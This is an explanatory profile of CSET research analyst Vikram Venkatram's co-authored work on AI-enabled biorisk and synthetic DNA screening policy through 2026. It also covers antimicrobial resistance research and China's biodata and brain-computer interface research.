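# Vikram Venkatram on AI-enabled biological risks and biotechnology policy

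## Venkatram's path to CSET and first work on biotechnology, to 2023

Vikram Venkatram is a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who writes about biotechnology, artificial intelligence and US policy on both. Venkatram's work, most of it co-authored, covers biological data and competition with China, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and the testing and governance of AI models that might help someone do biological harm.

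According to the biography on CSET's website, Venkatram has a bachelor's degree in science, technology and international affairs, with a minor in biology, and a master's in security studies, both from Georgetown. Venkatram interned at the US State Department and at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs. The Atlantic Council's page for its summer 2021 interns lists Venkatram, by then a second-year master's student, in its Forward Defense programme, with interests including pandemic preparedness and bioethics. Before joining CSET, Venkatram worked on biosecurity, the response to biological hazards, surveillance, and neuroscience that has both civilian and military uses. Venkatram returned to this last subject in 2024, contributing to a CSET study of Chinese brain-computer interfaces.

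CSET is a policy research organisation in Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service that studies the security implications of new technologies, mainly AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. It advises decision-makers, in practice mostly the US government. CSET's *Bio-Risk* page, which describes its biotechnology research, lists three staff: Venkatram, the research fellow Steph Batalis and the data scientist Katherine Quinn. Venkatram's co-authors on the early pieces were Batalis, Quinn and another colleague, Caroline Schuerger.

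### Biorisk, dual-use and the AI tools

Biorisk is the chance that a pathogen or toxin causes harm, whether by nature, accident or intent. It covers flu strains that jump from birds to people, laboratory leaks and attacks. This breadth matters here because the early CSET pieces focus far more on natural disease than on attackers. Biosafety usually means preventing accidents, and biosecurity means preventing misuse, though *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* (2023) includes both negligent and deliberate misuse under biosecurity.

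Knowledge, data or tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, which is very hard to avoid in biology. *RFI Response* (Batalis and Venkatram, 2024), a reply to US government questions about AI models for chemistry and biology, gives the example of a hypothetical model that makes proteins more stable. The physics is the same for a common research protein, a protein drug and a protein toxin, so a model that can improve the first two can also improve the third. Such a model is always dual-use, so the useful questions are what a given tool adds and for whom.

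Their reply separates three kinds of tool. Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language, and the most common fear is that one could guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. Biological design tools (BDTs) predict, simulate or design biological molecules and systems. The best-known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Shape matters because most medicines fit their target protein like a key in a lock, as the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America’s Future?* explains. The fear about BDTs is that a malicious user could design a pathogen or toxin that is new, or worse than those found in nature. Autonomous experimental platforms control laboratory equipment and carry out experiments, so a malicious user might rely on one to carry out a plan as well as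 to devise it.

CSET's fullest treatment of who can use these tools is *AI and Biorisk*, which Batalis wrote alone. Batalis assessed the tools available in autumn 2023 and found that chatbots mostly help novices, while biological design tools (BDTs) mostly help experts. Chatbots can explain jargon and gather scattered information for novices, but they mainly save experts time on routine tasks. BDTs at that point required both biological and programming skill. A user had to choose the right tool, set it up sensibly, judge the output and then test it in a laboratory, which novices were unlikely to manage. Batalis also stressed that both groups could cause harm without AI, and that a digital design can't cause harm until someone makes it. In 2023, it was unclear how much a chatbot added to an ordinary internet search.

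The three categories still help describe what a tool does, but they are now a poor guide to how much skill its user needs. Batalis foresaw that this division of users would break down once a chatbot could take a plain-language request, choose and run the design tool, and then explain the result or operate the laboratory equipment. In 2023, the early versions were not mature enough to guide a beginner through the process. By 2024, the arms-control review CNTR Monitor, which sorts the tools into nearly the same three groups, was warning that the lines between them were blurring. By 2026, according to CSET, leading AI companies were restricting access to their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, partly out of concern about misuse in biology.

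Venkatram's vocabulary also changed. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, which Batalis and Venkatram wrote in November 2023 about the executive order on AI, recognises only chatbots and biological design tools (BDTs). The 2024 reply to the US AI Safety Institute's request for information adds autonomous platforms, which the government had itself listed. *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), the response to the same request from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, quotes an official list of model types that ends with "autonomous experimental platforms".

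### Medicines first: the early CSET pieces

The earliest item on Venkatram's CSET list, *Comment to the National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative*, is about factories, workers and vaccines, and contains none of this AI vocabulary. President Biden created the initiative by executive order on 12 September 2022 so that products Americans invent in the United States would also be made there, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *Biden Administration Announces New Goals and Priorities to Advance Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing*. The US standards agency NIST defines biomanufacturing as the use of biological systems to produce goods and services at commercial scale. The White House science office then asked the public for advice, and Schuerger, Batalis and Venkatram wrote the CSET comment in response. It probably dates from the winter of 2022–23, since its latest citations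 are from October 2022 and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's reply to the same request, *Response to RFI; National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative* (2023), is dated 20 January.

The comment deals mainly with medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and other products that protect people against pathogens. Schuerger, Batalis and Venkatram argue that research on pathogens with pandemic potential is reactive, and that the government should fund work on a wide range of them before an outbreak. Markets alone won't do this, because development is slow and profit margins are thin, so they propose limited tax credits for start-ups and small firms, and government purchasing to help young industries reach scale. They report that foreign suppliers account for nearly half of the vaccines US regulators have approved, which would slow the country's response in an emergency,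 and they propose moving production to the United States. They also want flexible factories that can switch products in a crisis, and training programmes open to high-school graduates and to workers who have lost jobs elsewhere in manufacturing.

Some of the evidence was thin at the time. The vaccine figure came from CSET analysis that was still awaiting publication. The claim about reactive research came from "an initial look", in the comment's words, and its source was a CSET webinar.

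Two of the answers point towards Venkatram's later work. One concerns biodata, such as genetic sequences and clinical outcomes. The United States holds a lot of it but lacks standardised, usable formats, while China draws on large standardised genetic holdings for its own medicine and bioeconomy, the part of an economy based on biological research and manufacturing. The other concerns oversight. Schuerger, Batalis and Venkatram write that existing federal programmes cover only a fraction of American research on pathogens, and that the government should expand and connect them to cover all research on dangerous pathogens in high-containment laboratories. They favour lighter regulation of manufacturing, with faster approval when a manufacturer updates a production line. They also propose treating biomanufacturing as critical infrastructure, with protection against insiders as well as outsiders.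 The comment discusses risks from outbreaks, weak supply chains, theft and laboratories at some length, but does not mention AI.

The initiative's later goals look similar. *Launching the National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative* (Glaven, 2024), a White House official's presentation, listed a secure biological data ecosystem, more manufacturing capacity, workforce development and stronger management of biological risk. The similarity is weak evidence that CSET changed anyone's mind, since the original request had already asked about most of those subjects.

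AI first appears in Venkatram's work in *Large Language Models in Biology*, a short CSET article by Batalis, Schuerger and Venkatram that CSET dates to 16 June 2023. ChatGPT had been out for about half a year, and the three wanted to balance the many articles on the dangers of language models. They acknowledge in one sentence that such systems might someday help untrained people make biological or chemical weapons, and spend the rest of the article on how language models already help scientists.

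Their first example is drug discovery. A chemical language model learns patterns in molecules written as text and uses them to predict which compounds might act on a disease-causing protein. In certain cases, they write, these models had already outperformed traditional methods, and Nvidia and AstraZeneca had released one, MegaMolBART, that other researchers could build on. Other teams had used language models to improve antibodies or design new ones. The second example is genetics, where the text is DNA, a string of A, C, G and T. The human genome has more than three billion pairs of these letters, too many for people to connect every gene to its function by hand, and a model might find patterns too subtle to see otherwise. One such model tracked mutations in the virus behind COVID-19 and predicted possible variants of concern, and its developers won a Gordon Bell Special Prize for the work.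 The third and most tentative example is precision medicine. A model that reads electronic health records could help a doctor fit a treatment to a particular patient, but the chatbots that Google and Microsoft were developing for clinicians were still being tested for safety and accuracy.

That article uses "language model" for both chatbots that read patient files and models that propose antibodies. Both are language models in the technical sense, but in the terms Batalis and Venkatram adopted a few months later, the second is a biological design tool (BDT). The article's one sentence on risk is about untrained people, which is a concern about chatbots. Most of the benefits it describes come from models of chemistry and DNA, but it omits the risks of those models, which involve expert users.

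The article's account of the promise has held up well. Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology* describes a later model, C2S-Scale, that represents a cell as a "sentence". Given that sentence and a description of a treatment, the model writes a new sentence showing how the cell's gene activity should change. Batalis, Schuerger and Venkatram's requests to the government were modest by comparison. They asked it to train and keep researchers who know both computer science and biology, build databases that reflect real human diversity while protecting privacy, and give academics cheap access to computing power.

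The longest of the early pieces, *The Antimicrobial Resistance Research Landscape and Emerging Solutions*, is a CSET data brief from November 2023. It returns to disease, this time to a biorisk that involves no attacker. Antimicrobial resistance arises when a drug kills most of the microbes in a patient or an animal and the hardiest survive to multiply. Overprescription and the routine dosing of healthy livestock speed this up. Venkatram and Quinn cite an estimate that resistant bacteria directly killed 1.27 million people in 2019. New drugs are scarce. Regulators approved twelve new antibiotics between 2017 and June 2022, and ten belonged to classes to which microbes were already resistant.

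To survey global research on antimicrobial resistance, Venkatram and Quinn searched CSET's collection of more than 260 million scientific publications, first for work on microbes and then, within those results, for terms linked to resistance. They revised the terms three times and had an outside specialist check them. The search returned 211,831 papers on resistance from 2000 to 2021, about 15% of some 1.4 million on microbes, and the share rose over the period. CSET's own experts read a random sample of 300 papers from the two sets and found about 4% irrelevant. This check couldn't measure how many relevant papers the search had missed, and for that Venkatram and Quinn relied on the specialists' confidence in the keywords.

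The United States produced around 20% of the papers and China around 19%, each more than three times as many as Britain, in third place. By 2021 China was publishing more per year than the United States. The one-point American lead is uncertain because all the keywords were in English. Venkatram and Quinn acknowledge that this could lower the worldwide count, and it seems likely to lower China's more than America's. The American lead in collaboration seems more secure, since China, Britain and India each wrote more joint papers with US researchers than with those of any other country. Only 12% of China's microbial research dealt with resistance, which Venkatram and Quinn interpret as a sign that its work on resistance grew with Chinese microbiology in general, not out of special concern about resistance. In Nigeria the figure was 28%, but no African country was among the twenty largest publishers,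 even though sub-Saharan Africa has the most deaths per head from resistance.

The most important finding for policy is that little of this research concerned new kinds of treatment. Venkatram and Quinn counted papers on phage therapy (using viruses that infect bacteria to treat infections), synthetic antimicrobials not found in nature, the microbes that live in the human body, and biotechnology generally. Together, these made up 7% of the total, and about 11% in 2021. Phages alone must account for less than that, even though "phage therapy" was one of the search terms used to find papers on resistance. The novel work attracted more citations than the rest. The low count doesn't prove that the field is neglecting good ideas, since some may be hard to make work. In *Emerging opportunities for intervention*, the Geneva foundation GESDA also describes phage therapy as largely untapped. It says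 researchers need to understand better how phages and their host bacteria interact before they can be sure of picking a phage that kills its target.

Venkatram and Quinn also checked whether the World Health Organization's 2017 list of priority pathogens had affected research. Fifty-seven percent of the papers discussed at least one microbe on the list, but research on those microbes grew no faster after the list came out than research on others. They note that four years of data is a short window, and they conclude, as in the biomanufacturing comment, that research takes years to change direction, so the government should fund it ahead of the threat. They recommend more money for the novel approaches, more cooperation with the countries most affected by resistance, and legislation to repair the market for new drugs. One bill then before Congress, the PASTEUR Act, would have the government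 pay drug companies a subscription for access to new antimicrobials, so that a company could earn a return on a drug that doctors ought to use sparingly. The recommendations do not address possible misuse of the new techniques.

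## Screening orders for synthetic DNA, from the 2023 executive order to 2026

Venkatram first wrote about the misuse of biotechnology in November 2023, the same month as the brief on antimicrobial resistance. In a CSET analysis of the biological parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, he and Batalis most welcomed a rule on the purchase of custom DNA. By late 2026 another administration had replaced that rule with a stricter one, but buyers without federal money were still not covered, a gap that Batalis and Venkatram had pointed out.

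### How sellers check an order

A biologist who needs a stretch of DNA can send its sequence to a company online and receive the molecule by post within days. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and engineered microbes. But a customer could also order the gene for a toxin, or one that makes a pathogen more dangerous. Scientists can also rebuild some viruses entirely from their DNA or RNA.

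Asimov Press describes how Larry Wayne Harris, an American, ordered plague bacteria from a laboratory supplier in the 1990s. He kept calling to ask when they would arrive, which worried an employee, who alerted the Centers for Disease Control. Ordering the bacteria wasn't illegal, and the case led to laws restricting such sales. Custom DNA weakens those laws, because a buyer could try to make a pathogen instead of buying one. Nucleic acid synthesis screening is meant to prevent this by having sellers of DNA and RNA check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is.

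Software checks the order by comparing it with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. It is meant to flag sequences of concern, which are those that could contribute to harm. According to Big Think, many sellers use a traffic-light system in which green orders go through, red ones are a clear warning, and yellow covers cases such as a harmless gene from a dangerous organism.

Sellers check customers against sanctions lists and look at their employers and past research. A home delivery address or a personal email account may count against a buyer. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, gives the example of a scientist who has published on fungi and suddenly orders viral sequences. There could be an innocent explanation, but Diggans would want a detailed conversation first.

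These conversations are expensive. A 2015 J. Craig Venter Institute report, cited by Big Think, found that about 5% of orders to members of the main industry consortium needed a closer look. Screening a green order cost $1.25, a yellow one $209 and a red one $598. At those prices, the flagged 5% would account for roughly nine-tenths or more of the total screening cost, which therefore depends largely on how broadly someone defines a sequence of concern.

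### Section 4.4 and the CSET analysis

Screening synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States until 2023, although government advisers had been recommending mandatory checks for many years. The Department of Health and Human Services had issued screening guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and many sellers had promised to screen when they joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry body, but nobody could enforce the guidance or the promises.

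Section 4.4 of Biden's October 2023 executive order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for screening synthetic DNA and RNA orders. Every research project with federal funding would then have to buy its synthetic DNA and RNA from companies that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security had to test the system and report each year on how to strengthen it.

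The section also required two studies. Homeland Security had to advise the president on which types of AI model most increased the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on how to regulate those models. The Defense Department had to commission a National Academies study of AI models trained on biological data and of the security implications of government-owned datasets.

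Batalis and Venkatram supported the screening rule and expected it to capture most biological research. Their questions about the studies mostly concerned method. Existing rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous don't adequately define how much risk is too much, so they asked what framework experts would use to compare biorisk with and without AI. They also asked whether ordinary life scientists would have a say alongside the weapons specialists.

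Their main technical doubt about screening concerned fixed lists of dangerous sequences. They wrote that such a list is likely to be incomplete and that a capable person can evade it. They wanted to know who would choose the sequences and how the government would update the framework as technology changed or tests exposed weaknesses.

The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* recounts how researchers rebuilt the horsepox virus in 2017 from DNA they had bought legally. Horsepox doesn't harm people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and the consortium's checks missed it because they flagged only listed agents and toxins. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later called static lists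 insufficient for a world in which people can design novel organisms fairly easily, though they thought the AI systems of the time were well short of that. A Microsoft-led team has since shown that some AI-designed variants of harmful proteins can escape screening software, and worked with sellers to close the gaps it found.

Batalis and Venkatram also asked whether the framework would cover benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, describes devices the size of a minifridge that produce short strands in *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024). A laboratory with such a machine doesn't need to order DNA, so no seller sees the sequence. The health department's 2023 guidance had already recommended that manufacturers build in a check before the machine makes anything, according to *Synthetic nucleic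 acid screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, ASPR.

The order set the same 180 days for writing the framework and for consulting industry. Batalis and Venkatram also asked how companies could influence a text that officials were drafting at the same time, and whether industry would get another chance to comment once it was in use.

### Three buyers under the rule

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant, a privately funded biotech firm and a person working alone at home each want the same gene from a dangerous virus. The laboratory must use a seller that screens orders, as a condition of its funding. The seller's software flags the gene, an employee confirms that the laboratory works on the virus, and the seller ships the order.

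The firm receives no federal money, so under the rule it may buy from any seller, though it might still choose a careful one. The person at home is in the same legal position but has no colleagues or safety committee who might notice something odd. This person faces a check only if the seller runs one.

The rule is strictest for buyers who already work under a good deal of supervision. Batalis and Venkatram acknowledged that it would not affect lone malicious actors who have no federal funding or don't use it for their plans. They concluded that if policymakers worry about that scenario, "complete risk mitigation" will need legislation that makes screening universal.

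The rule could still help indirectly. A seller that wants university customers has to set up screening, and may then find it simplest to screen every customer. Universities can also apply the rule more broadly. Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) extended it to all the university's life-science research, including privately funded projects on campus, but this doesn't cover companies or people working at home.

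### The 2024 framework and the June panel

OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024 and presented screening as a targeted way to limit AI-enabled misuse of biotechnology. Federally funded buyers would have to use sellers that attested to following the framework, but the government did not verify those statements.

The framework covered benchtop synthesizers. Their manufacturers had to check customers and, from October 2026, would also have to screen sequences, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies*. Sellers of DNA had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the individual letters of DNA or RNA. They could exempt sequences that technically counted as being of concern but posed no known risk of disease or toxicity, according to the center's guide for sellers (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

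On 6 June 2024 Venkatram moderated a CSET webinar on the order's progress. The panelists were Batalis, the biosecurity consultant Sarah Carter, and Matthew Walsh, a doctoral candidate at Johns Hopkins and fellow at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. A CSET review the following month combined their remarks with a progress report. Homeland Security had delivered its study to the president, and the National Academies had chosen a committee, which began meeting that June. The standards agency NIST was working with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium to gather advice on technical standards from companies and other experts, which partly answered the question about industry's role.

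Carter said the rule built on years of earlier work, including the Venter Institute's 2015 report, a research programme run by the US intelligence community and practices sellers had developed for themselves. All three panelists thought choosing the sequences would be harder than it looked, because the risk of a sequence depends on how someone uses it. Batalis said where to draw the line was "a really big question". Walsh stressed that officials would have to keep updating the system after building it.

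Carter made probably the most practical criticism, which was that many flagged orders end in a judgement about whether the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence, but "there's very few resources about how those decisions should be made". Under the framework, sellers were supposed to assess their customers, but they had little guidance when an unfamiliar customer ordered a flagged gene.

On the panel, Carter argued that the studies should assess AI's benefits for the life sciences as well as its risks, while Walsh wanted results that officials could use, for instance to decide who should have access to a model. All three wanted comparisons of what people can do with and without AI.

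### Who counts as a legitimate customer

The problem that Carter raised reappears in an article by Batalis and Venkatram on the difficulties of screening DNA orders, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 7 April 2025 and summarised in CSET's *How to stop bioterrorists from buying dangerous DNA* (2025). According to CSET's *Cómo impedir que los bioterroristas compren ADN peligroso*, a repost of the summary under a Spanish title, they argue that there is no objective way to decide which genuine researchers are "good enough" to be sent a sequence of concern, and they expect these decisions to get harder as more sequences fall into that category.

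A seller can confirm that a customer works at a university, but it is much harder to judge whether a new doctoral student, a small start-up or a scientist changing fields should have a particular viral gene. Two careful sellers could easily disagree. Some sellers may be so strict that they turn away legitimate researchers, while others may approve anyone with an institutional email address.

Limiting sequences of concern to those with a demonstrated role in causing disease would reduce the number of such decisions. Much of a dangerous virus's genome may be harmless on its own, and flagging all of it takes up time that sellers could spend on the few orders that matter. The exemption in the 2024 framework was a step in this direction. The Venter Institute's figures are another reason for a narrow definition, since flagged orders cost much more than green ones.

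I think Batalis and Venkatram's worry survives this proposal, though in a weaker form.

A narrow definition would leave sellers with fewer hard cases, but those remaining would involve the most dangerous sequences, which vaccine developers have good reasons to order. It would also miss sequences whose role in disease nobody has yet studied. Considering function can lengthen the list as well as shorten it. Diggans wants screening to consider what a protein does, so that it flags a new protein that acts like a known toxin even if that protein resembles nothing in the databases.

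### Revocation, delay and the November 2026 policy

President Trump had revoked the order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, before the Bulletin article appeared. The framework remained in place, and its purchasing requirement was due to take effect on 26 April. On 5 May, Trump signed a new order on the safety and security of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

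The deadline passed on 3 August 2025 without a revised framework. On its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR said only that a revision was coming. The National Institutes of Health said it would follow the 2024 version, according to the Arms Control Association, while other organisations paused.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, and the policy will be in full force by October 2027. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that NIST has verified, confirm each customer's identity, report flagged orders to the federal authorities,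 and keep their records for at least eight years. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, as the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

The policy addresses several of the doubts from 2023. NIST will maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will red-team suppliers and screening systems by trying to defeat their safeguards. Except for limited offline use, benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorised. Penalties are also heavier. A recipient that commits a violation can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

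Biosecurity experts gave the policy a cautious welcome. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (Wang Fang, 2026) summarises reactions that the journal Science collected. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but criticised its vague wording and the lack of checks on pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may, but need not, offer to buy back or exchange those already in laboratories.

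It is less clear whether the policy helps with the subjective decisions described in the Bulletin article. NIST can standardise how sellers verify a customer's identity and when they report an order, but a standard for judging whether a real scientist's reasons for an order are good enough would be much harder to write.

### The buyers still outside the rule

The new policy changes little for the three buyers. The university laboratory faces a stricter system, while the private firm and the person at home remain outside it. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that nothing enforces this. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also rewrite the policy, as this one did.

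The gap matters less if more sellers screen anyway. Big Think cites a global map by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. In December 2025, the map showed 69 companies that definitely screened, about a tenth of those listed. Another 16 did not screen, and the practices of more than 600 others were unknown.

This appears to conflict with Batalis and Venkatram's 2023 statement that most commercial providers had committed to screening through the industry consortium. The statement is easier to defend if providers are measured by volume, since the consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. But a small company can also fill a dangerous order, so the number of companies matters for security too.

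IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from June 2026, sets a target of roughly 80% of providers screening, which it estimates would meaningfully reduce risk as long as a malicious buyer can't tell which ones do. That target is less demanding than the "complete" mitigation Batalis and Venkatram had in mind, but the strategy supports their case for a mandate, since two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved even 80%.

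Congress has yet to require screening by law. Three bills introduced in 2023 and 2024 did not advance. In February 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill to make screening mandatory, with audits and fines that could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. That June, GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* backed the same goal. Its signatories call the evidence on present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and argue that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. In 2023, Batalis and Venkatram had similarly supported a screening requirement while calling AI's effect on biorisk unclear.

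By November, both chambers had bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer selling to American or foreign customers, and to pass it early in the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, which would stop competitors from saving money by skipping screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also sees unusual bipartisan and industry support, but warns of gridlock in Congress and of companies gaining too much influence over the rules.

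Even with an American mandate, foreign governments would still set the rules for their own sellers. Britain has issued voluntary guidance, and the European Union has proposed screening safeguards in its Biotech Act. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could push foreign companies to screen even without a treaty.

Even worldwide screening might not be enough. Gronvall notes that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help however an outbreak starts. The funder Sentinel Bio has made DNA screening a priority, but in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write that advances in DNA assembly and AI already make screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself. Sentinel Bio is funding checks on shorter sequences and starting a programme on other points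 of control, such as contract and automated laboratories. It says it would give screening a lower priority if screening stopped being robust.

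## Biological data and competition with China, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Venkatram returned to the biomanufacturing comment's contrast between America's unstandardised biodata and China's large, standardised holdings. In *China and Medical AI*, Schuerger, Venkatram and Quinn (2024) argue that China could become the leader in medical AI (AI used for human health) because its government treats biodata as a national resource. They focus on the economic stakes and mostly leave aside national security and ethics. They also expect the leading country to have an outsized influence on research standards and norms elsewhere.

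### Why medical AI needs so much data

A model that predicts how patients will respond to a cancer drug has to be trained on data from earlier patients. It may need the DNA of each tumour, scans, a medical history and a record of what happened after treatment, because a DNA sequence alone doesn't show which mutations matter. It also needs data from many patients, because a mutation that one person in 10,000 carries would appear about a hundred times in a million records, but probably not at all in a small hospital's files.

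If two hospitals code the same diagnosis differently, someone also has to reconcile their records before a model can learn from both. Schuerger and colleagues write that this work delays American developers, who also need to partner with a hospital or research institute to get some kinds of data. Once a product is in use, it generates more records, which can improve the next version, so an early lead may grow.

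### How China collects, guards and uses biodata

A national plan from 2021 requires Chinese hospitals to digitise their records, and the earlier Healthy China 2030 plan calls for common standards and connected data centres. A precision medicine programme that began in 2016 has a budget of $9.2 billion over 15 years and aims to sequence more than 100 million human genomes.

Some of the collection is coercive. Schuerger and colleagues cite findings by Human Rights Watch and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that government programmes had taken DNA, iris scans and other data from millions of people without informed consent, including in Xinjiang and Tibet. In 2021 two journals retracted papers by Chinese government laboratories that had used DNA from Uyghurs.

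China also gets data from abroad, partly through BGI, a sequencing company in Shenzhen that ran the China National GeneBank. BGI agreed to buy a Californian competitor, Complete Genomics, in 2012, and one of its subsidiaries has US certification to test samples from American hospitals. According to press reports that Schuerger and colleagues cite, BGI developed prenatal tests with the Chinese military and has shared some data from them, including from tests done outside China, with the GeneBank.

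Very little data leaves China. Foreign organisations may not collect or store human genetic material there, and they need a Chinese partner to use any. Researchers need a security assessment before they publish data in a foreign journal. In 2020 the journal Cell published a lung cancer study even though its authors, citing Chinese rules, would not deposit the raw genetic data. By contrast, anyone can download sequences from GenBank, the main American database, or structures from the Protein Data Bank. Chinese researchers can therefore combine the world's public data with their own, while Americans have only the public data. Most of the report's argument depends on this asymmetry.

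The Chinese government also funds research and supports companies. In 2010 the state-owned China Development Bank provided BGI with $1.5 billion. Industrial clusters put companies next to universities and state laboratories. In 2022 the medical regulator widened the range of data that developers of AI devices may use and sped up certification. Yidu Tech, which sells AI systems to hospitals, says it had analysed 1.3 billion medical records from 500 hospitals by 2021. Infervision's software for reading lung scans is approved in China, Europe and the United States.

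### Plans and results

Schuerger and colleagues write that it is hard to tell how well the government's plans have worked, and that companies have good reason to exaggerate. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly struggled to get medical products approved while smaller specialists succeeded, so size and official favour were evidently not enough for approval. The report's list of policies stops at September 2023.

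Its main measure of results is a count of research papers. The number of medical AI papers grew in both the United States and China from 2010 to 2021, when the United States was still narrowly ahead. The count doesn't measure quality, and as in the study of antimicrobial resistance, it probably understates China's share because most of the papers were in English.

Schuerger and colleagues' boldest claim is that Chinese researchers have access to "far more biodata" than Americans do. This follows from the rules on access, but they didn't measure how much of China's data is complete, consistent or open to the researchers who want it. They say the GeneBank holds more than 10 million genetic samples. A later Bloomberg story gives a similar figure for what is apparently the same institution, but that figure includes samples from animals, plants and marine organisms as well as people.

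The emphasis on central strategy can also be disputed. In Progress Educational Trust's *Why I worry differently about China's biobanks*, a scholar who has studied Chinese life-science governance for two decades shares the concern about biobanks but objects to accounts in which one all-powerful state actor controls the field. If the scholar is right, a list of national policies is a weak guide to what hospitals and companies do with their data.

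The report recommends that policymakers take China's possible lead into account when they design policy on American competitiveness and data infrastructure, but it doesn't detail how. Its most concrete warning is that Chinese medical AI in American hospitals could send patients' data back to China, though it cites no case of this happening.

### Counting brain research

Two months earlier, Venkatram had contributed to *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which tried to check Chinese ambitions against published research. Brain-computer interfaces connect a brain directly to a computer through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. Doctors developed them for patients with paralysis and similar conditions, but the study examined their use in healthy people, for instance to monitor attention or improve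 mental abilities.

A search of CSET's collection for 2020 to 2022 returned 1,562 papers with Chinese affiliations. Two neuroscience experts separately judged whether each paper showed a current or potential use for enhancement, beyond restoring lost function, and both found such a use in only 106. The team added 35 papers from other sources, then looked for more through co-authors, citations and the most prominent researchers, with the experts checking each batch. The final set had 663 papers. A similar review cut 346 patents to 114.

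The experts sorted this material into 14 categories by technique and application. Most of the work used EEG, which reads electrical signals through the scalp without surgery, and a surprising amount dealt with detecting emotions. Hannas and colleagues conclude that China's non-invasive research is comparable to that of other scientifically advanced countries, and that its work on implants is catching up. One of the experts, Georgetown neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, wrote that controlling drones with scalp electrodes was a gimmick at that point, since ordinary hand controls work much better.

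About 84% of the papers had no foreign institution among their authors. American researchers contributed to 50 papers and British ones to 21. Hannas and colleagues suggest that Chinese research in this field doesn't depend on direct foreign collaboration, but co-authorship doesn't measure other kinds of foreign help. They profile several leading Chinese scientists and company founders who trained in the United States.

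The method is good for finding people and institutions. In a check, 13 of the 15 working scientists who had won a Chinese prize in the field had papers in the selected set. The method is less useful for measuring the size of the field, because following co-authors leads to more work from the same networks. The team did not collect a matching set of American papers, so the comparison between countries rests on the experts' general knowledge. A paper's topic may also fit more than one purpose. Research on reading attention from brain signals could serve a driver-safety product as easily as a national plan to merge human and machine intelligence.

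Hannas and colleagues recommend that an international consortium monitor the technology. Official support in China has since become more explicit. According to BioSpectrum Asia's *Mind Over Matter*, seven ministries and agencies have issued a joint policy to develop the industry, and Beijing alone filed 484 patents related to these interfaces in 2024. That figure isn't comparable with the study's 114 patents, which met much narrower criteria.

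### Whether to restrict biological data

In December 2024 Batalis and Venkatram considered whether the government should keep some data away from AI developers. Their reply to the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, is mostly about testing models, but they also argue that restrictions on data would be hard to design and would have real drawbacks.

The first difficulty is deciding which data are risky. Public health agencies need pathogen genomes for models that track new variants of a virus, and drug developers need records of which chemicals are toxic for models that predict side effects, even though both kinds of data seem risky. Batalis and Venkatram accept that the government might define a small set of high-risk data, such as specific genetic elements from regulated pathogens and toxins, but they expect any broader definition to be "subjective and imprecise".

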